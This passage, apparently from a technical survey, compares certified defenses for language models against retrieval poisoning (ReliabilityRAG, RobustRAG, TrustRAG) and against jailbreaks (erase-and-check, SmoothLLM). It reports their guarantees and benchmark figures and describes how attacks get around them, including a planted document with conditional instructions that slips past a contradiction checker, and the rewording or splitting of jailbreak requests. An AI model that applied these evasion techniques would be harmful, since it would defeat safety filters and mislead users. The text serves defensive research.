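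Checking every subset takes too long for 50 documents, so the program draws 20 random pairs and looks for the largest consistent set of pairs. Each document is 0.9 times as likely to be drawn as the one above it, which makes the first about 175 times as likely as the last. If planted documents have a tenth of the total weight, about as much as the top document alone, a pair contains none of them with probability 0.9², or 0.81. The chance that at least half of the 20 pairs contain no planted documents is at least 97.9%.

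The guarantee covers which documents the program selects, not whether the final answer is right. If the contradiction checker is perfect and fewer than half of the documents are planted, the program selects exactly the genuine ones. If the checker is imperfect, the proof covers cases where at most a fifth of the documents are planted. In those cases, the risk of selecting a planted document shrinks rapidly as the number of documents grows.

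The conditions are hard to meet, however. With eight genuine documents out of ten, the checker's rate of falsely reporting a contradiction between two genuine answers must be below 1 in 16. With 40 out of 50, the limit is 1 in 80, so any checker with a fixed error rate fails the condition once there are enough documents. In simulations with ten documents and a 5% error rate, the method still worked well until about three documents were planted.

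The proof also assumes that the checker's errors are independent. But an attacker who fools the checker against one genuine answer can probably use the same wording to fool it against similar ones. The guarantee is therefore weaker than RobustRAG's, which doesn't depend on how well a model recognizes contradictions.

In tests, the gain in ordinary performance was clear. The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini with ten documents, one of which contained planted instructions.

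| Defense | Questions, no attack | Planted at rank 1 | Planted at rank 10 | Biographies, no attack | Planted at rank 1 | Planted at rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

The tests used 500 questions from Natural Questions. These figures are for particular attacks, so a better attack could lower ReliabilityRAG's. The researchers tried one adaptive attack, which exploited the fact that the checker rarely flags a contradiction between "A" and "A or B". When the planted document ranked first of 50, the attack raised the share of questions for which the program selected it from 61.4% to 72.4%. Accuracy didn't fall, because the model usually answered A when other documents supported it.

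They described a more dangerous attack but didn't test it. A planted document could contain an instruction to answer correctly if the model reads that document alone and wrongly otherwise. The document would pass the contradiction check, then take effect when the model reads the selected documents together. They considered this impractical because a planted document must eventually disagree with the genuine ones, but the check happens before that disagreement appears. The attack doesn't work against RobustRAG with one passage per group, because the model never reads two passages together.

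Shen and colleagues also rejected the assumption behind TrustRAG, another team's defense, that malicious documents form a separate cluster in a model's internal representations. Mittal's group had attacked the same assumption in backdoor defenses in 2022, but it still appears in newer work. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on how far planted passages can shift the combined representation of the retrieved text. The paper says it doesn't assume strict separation between genuine and planted passages, but it uses a separability assumption to argue that the combined representation stays close to those of the genuine passages. The limit also doesn't establish that the model's answer is correct. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) removes documents that are outliers in a model's internal representations, and reports that this still works against attackers who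 know the whole system.

### Why jailbreaks are harder to certify

RobustRAG's proof works because most of the retrieved passages are genuine and can outweigh the planted one. In a jailbreak, the attacker usually writes the whole prompt, so there is no genuine majority. The attacker can also reword a request, translate it, present it as fiction or spread it over several messages. A guarantee limited to 20 changed words would not cover most of these changes, and a limit loose enough to include them would also let the attacker turn any prompt into any other.

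A certificate also needs a definition of failure that a program can check. Factual questions usually have a reference answer to compare against, but people may disagree about whether a partial answer to a harmful request is harmful. Researchers have therefore tried to certify narrower claims, for example that a safety filter will still recognize a harmful prompt after an attacker adds a few tokens.

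*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) defends against adversarial prompts with erase-and-check. The program erases different sets of tokens from the prompt, runs a filter on each shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If the attacker has added no more tokens than the program can erase, one version is the original harmful request. PatchCleanser similarly relies on the fact that one of its masks must hide the whole patch.

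The program needs 21 checks to cover an addition of up to 20 tokens at the end of a prompt. It needs 4,526 if the attacker can insert up to three tokens anywhere and the resulting prompt is 30 tokens long. Running time is the method's main limitation, but more checks also make the filter more likely to reject a harmless prompt. The guarantee doesn't help if the filter misses the original request or if the attacker rewords it.

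SmoothLLM changes random characters in several copies of the prompt, has the model answer each copy, and follows the majority. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives its certificate. If each of N copies independently fails to jailbreak the model with probability α, the defense succeeds with probability

sum over t from ⌈N/2⌉ to N of C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies from N. With ten copies and α at 0.8, that is 99.4%. But to calculate α, the proof assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed.

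*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) argues that this assumption rarely holds in practice, because the success rate of real attacks declines gradually as more characters change. It replaces the assumption with a probability estimated from known attacks. This is more realistic, but an attacker could look for a prompt that survives random changes better than those attacks do.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, avoid that dependence by limiting how many parts of the prompt the attacker may change. They report that their defense cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks on Llama 3 from 84.2% to 1.2%. Their certificate covers every prompt within that limit, but not a complete rewrite of the request.
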